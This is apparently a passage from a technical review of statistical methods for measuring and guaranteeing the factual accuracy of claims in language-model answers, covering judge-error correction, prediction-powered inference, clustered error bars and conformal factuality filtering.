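| Changed prompts | Does confidence fall when the prompt is unfamiliar or damaged? | Which prompts are unfamiliar or changed | Any false claim in an answer to an ordinary prompt |

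## How far can a small set of human labels go?

Most projects can't afford to check every claim by hand, but many can afford a few hundred checks. Researchers can use these human labels to correct the automatic labels on a much larger set of claims, or to choose a confidence cutoff below which a program deletes every claim. Both uses treat the human labels as the truth, although people make labelling errors too.

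### Correcting for known error rates

People first label a sample of claims that the automatic labeller has also judged. This shows what share $t$ of the true claims the labeller passes and what share $f$ of the false ones. If a share $\theta$ of a larger group of claims is true, the labeller passes a share

$$p = t\theta + f(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$\theta = \frac{p-f}{t-f}$$

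Suppose the labeller passes 95% of true claims and 25% of false ones. If the labeller passes 60% of the claims to which a model gave a confidence of 0.60, the model looks perfectly calibrated on those claims. But the share that is actually true is (0.60 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25), or 0.50, so the model is overconfident by 0.10.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They show that the uncorrected share is too high for groups with a low proportion of true claims and too low for groups with a high proportion. For the labeller in the example, the error changes direction when 83% of claims are true. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore look underconfident at a confidence of 0.50, where the labeller passes 60% of the claims, and overconfident at 0.95, where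 it passes 91.5%.

The correction adds uncertainty, because $t$ and $f$ are themselves estimates. With $n$ automatic labels, and human labels on $m_1$ true and $m_0$ false claims, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{t-f}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

With 1,000 automatic labels and human labels on 100 true and 100 false claims, the 95% interval in the example runs from 0.42 to 0.58. Using the automatic labels without correction gives a narrower interval, 0.57 to 0.63, which excludes the true value. More than half of the variance in the corrected estimate comes from the 100 false claims. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then collecting more of whichever kind of claim, true or false, contributes more uncertainty. Collecting more false claims is hard with biographies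 in which most claims are true, because nobody knows in advance which ones are false.

The correction also assumes that the labeller's error rates are the same at every level of confidence. Suppose the claims at 0.60 include popular misconceptions, and the labeller passes 40% of the false ones there instead of 25%. The share of true claims is then 0.36, but the correction still gives 0.50. Measuring the error rates separately in ten confidence groups would solve this but require about ten times as many human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate, and one version of its method lets them differ between kinds of output.

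A labeller's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the gap $t-f$ for judges grading two models' exam answers. On biology questions, Mistral Large's gap was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Because the formula divides by this gap, a small gap magnifies any mistake in the error rates. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. A labeller checked on one model's biographies therefore needs to be checked again for the next model.

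Researchers could use the same human labels to correct an AUROC for label noise, since the labels show how often the labeller's acceptances and rejections are wrong. This works only if the labeller's errors are unrelated to confidence.

None of these studies corrects the calibration of individual claims in long answers. Lee and colleagues tested their method on Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, and Fiedler used exam questions. The closest work on confidence scores is by Ilia and Aziz, who estimate judges' error rates from a small human-labelled sample. But they worked with short questions and used the estimates to evaluate the judges.

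### Adding the average difference

Prediction-powered inference corrects automatic labels without estimating two separate error rates. It takes the average automatic label on a large set and adds the average difference between human and automatic labels on a small one. With $N$ automatic labels $\tilde c_i$, and $n$ further claims that have both a human label $c_j$ and an automatic one, the estimate is

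$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde c_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(c_j-\tilde c_j)$$

Suppose the labeller again passes 60% of a large group of claims. People check 100 other claims from the same group and find 51 true, while the labeller passes 61. The average difference is −0.10, so the estimate is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50.

The claims that people check have to be a random sample of the group. If they came from biographies of famous people, in which 90% of claims are true, the labeller with the error rates above would pass 88% of them. The resulting correction of +0.02 would move the estimate from 0.60 to 0.62, further from the truth. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen formula avoids this problem if the labeller's errors depend only on whether a claim is true. Prediction-powered inference allows any pattern of errors, but the sample has to be representative.

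The automatic labels save less human work than one might expect. In the example, 100 human labels and 1,000 automatic ones together give about the same precision as 150 human labels alone. A refined version, which gives the automatic labels the best possible weight, can stretch $n$ human labels to at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between human and automatic labels. For this labeller, $\rho$ is 0.71, so even an unlimited supply of automatic labels would only make 100 human labels worth about 204.

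Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study the difficult but common case where the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges. They prove that no method that removes the judge's bias can then cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger savings were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

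A judge that reads good evidence may be more accurate than a model that wrote a biography from memory, so larger savings in human labels may be possible for claims. The limit is more relevant when the judge also works from memory. High agreement with people doesn't remove the need for a correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true labels 90% of the time can still overestimate or underestimate a model's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points.

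### Claims from one answer are not independent

The error bars above assume that each label provides separate information. Labels from the same biography often don't, because a model that confuses two people gets many details wrong at once. In the biography that described Rory Byrne as an Irish architect, all 11 claims were false.

Suppose people label all 30 claims in each of ten biographies, and the correlation between the correctness of two claims in the same biography is 0.2. The variance of the estimated share of true claims is then larger than for 300 independent claims by a factor of

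$$1 + (30-1)\times 0.2 = 6.8$$

The 300 labels therefore give only about as much information as 44 independent ones. If half of the claims are true, the standard error is 0.075, compared with 0.029 for 300 independent labels.

A bootstrap can account for this if it resamples whole answers. It draws answers at random with replacement, keeps all the claims in each one, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the error bar. Fiedler recommends resampling the unit that matches the design of the test, which is the whole answer when the claims come from long answers.

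Labelling one claim from each of 300 biographies would make better use of the budget for estimating accuracy or calibration, but it would be useless for within-answer AUROC.

### Deleting claims until the rest is right

Human labels can also determine which claims a reader sees. *Conformal factuality*, a method from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), splits an answer into claims, gives each a confidence score, deletes those below a cutoff, and merges the rest into a new text. The method uses labelled answers to set the cutoff, aiming for no false claims in, for example, 90% of new answers.

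Each labelled answer has a lowest safe cutoff, just above the score of its most confident false claim. In the first passage about Tolle, the only false claim was her birth year, with a confidence of 0.5, so a cutoff just above 0.5 would delete only that claim. If the birth year had a confidence of 0.85, the cutoff would have to be above 0.85, which would also delete six true claims and leave only the two about her studies.

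With $n$ labelled answers and an allowed failure rate of $\alpha$, the program sorts the safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and picks number

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 labelled answers and a 90% target, this is 100 × 0.9, so the program picks the 90th lowest cutoff.

The proof uses only the order of the cutoffs. If the new answer comes from the same source as the 99 labelled ones, its safe cutoff is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among them. In 90 of these 100 cases, it is no higher than the cutoff that the program picked, so the program removes every false claim. The confidence score doesn't have to be calibrated. Even a useless score meets the target, but the program then has to delete nearly everything.

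The 90% is also an average over possible sets of labelled answers. If someone labels 99 answers once and keeps the resulting cutoff, the true rate could be higher or lower. Under the same assumptions, it would usually be between 83% and 95%.

If the 99 answers were biographies with 30 claims each, annotators would have to label about 3,000 claims. They could save work by checking each answer's claims from highest to lowest confidence and stopping at the first false one, because the claims below it don't affect the safe cutoff. But the labels would then work only for the confidence score used to order the claims.

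### How much text is lost

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three datasets themselves, because they had found many errors in labels by crowd workers. They counted subjective statements as acceptable, so the opinion that Tolle's book is the best introduction to its subject could survive. Their best score was agreement with five further samples. The table gives approximate results for that score:

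| Dataset | Answers without errors before | Gain from deleting claims | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 25% | 55 points | Half |
| Natural Questions (search queries) | 75% | 15 points | A quarter |
| MATH (competition problems) | 75% | 15 points | A tenth |

Most of the filtered biographies were shorter but still informative. Filtering removed the date and place of birth from a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy but kept the details about his newspaper, books and teaching. It removed everything from the biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, and the program's output recommended using a search engine instead.

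To check the guarantee, the researchers split each dataset in half 1,000 times, choosing a cutoff on one half and testing it on the other. The average result was close to the target, but individual results had a standard deviation of about 0.09, partly because each test used only 25 answers.

### Different prompts need different cutoffs

A filter that leaves 90% of biographies free of errors overall might do so for 98% of biographies of famous people but only 82% of those of obscure people. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found a similar problem. With a single cutoff, the share of biographies that met the standard varied with how often people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page.

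Their method predicts a separate cutoff for each prompt from features such as page views. For a 90% target, it fits a regression that penalises setting the cutoff too low nine times as heavily as setting it too high by the same amount. If the features include markers for groups of prompts, the guarantee holds in each group. In their test, the method kept more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones.

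The researchers also let the promised rate vary, accepting a weaker promise to keep more of the text. The filter removed nearly all of GPT-3.5's answer about how often people need a shingles vaccine when the rate was fixed at 90%, but kept almost all of it at 63%. On medical questions, the researchers aimed to keep at least 70% of the claims. The method reported rates between 50% and 85%, which matched the rates they measured. A learned combination of four confidence scores also raised the share of claims kept at the 90% level from 24% to 39%.

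Biographies were harder. Their confidence scores were so weak that the main experiments allowed up to three false claims in each filtered biography.

In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) tested more groups and also studied the calibration of single claims. They used biographies of 8,541 people, with 77 overlapping groups based on attributes such as sex. For Llama 2 7B with agreement scores, ordinary rescaling left a typical gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.015 over the whole dataset but 0.24 in the worst group. Adding group membership to the rescaling reduced the worst gap to 0.08. These gaps are square roots of the published averages of squared gaps. The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, but the average over groups improved as well.

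The Brier score improved much less, from 0.152 to 0.143, so knowing a person's group did little to separate true claims from false ones. For filtered biographies, a single cutoff was almost exactly right overall but missed its target by up to 10 percentage points in the average group. Group-specific cutoffs reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them.

Both studies needed far more than a small set of labels. Liu and Wu used about 6,800 biographies to fit their corrections, and Cherian and colleagues used more than 5,000 to set their cutoffs. Language models labelled the claims in both studies, so the guarantees apply to the models' labels.

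### When the guarantee fails

Labelling errors are especially harmful when a single rejected claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. Suppose a filter has removed every false claim, but the labeller wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random. An answer with 15 claims then passes only 46% of the time. To reach a 90% pass rate, the filter would have to cut answers to about two claims. This may be one reason why Cherian and colleagues had to allow three errors in biographies, although they attribute the difficulty to weak confidence scores. If the labeller instead accepts false claims, the cutoff is too low, and fewer than 90% of the filtered answers are really free of errors.

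A cutoff is also reliable only if new answers resemble the labelled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* tests this on models that were given a reference text. The researchers set the cutoff using Mohri and Hashimoto's labelled GPT-4 claims, then applied it to answers from Qwen3 4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially at high targets and on mathematics. Some scoring methods kept the share above the target, but using them removed many more true claims, and they were less reliable with other models. A cutoff may therefore need new labels whenever the model changes.

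In another test, the researchers replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as they replaced more claims. Adding a high enough proportion of similar false claims to the labelled answers restored the target rate, but many more of the filtered answers were then empty.

Empty answers count as free of errors, which can make the guarantee look better than it is. Suppose that, of every 100 filtered answers, 30 are empty and 90 contain no false claim. Those 90 include the 30 empty ones, so only 60 of the 70 answers with any text are error-free, or 86%. The paper therefore recommends also reporting how many answers still contain a claim and how many of those are fully correct.
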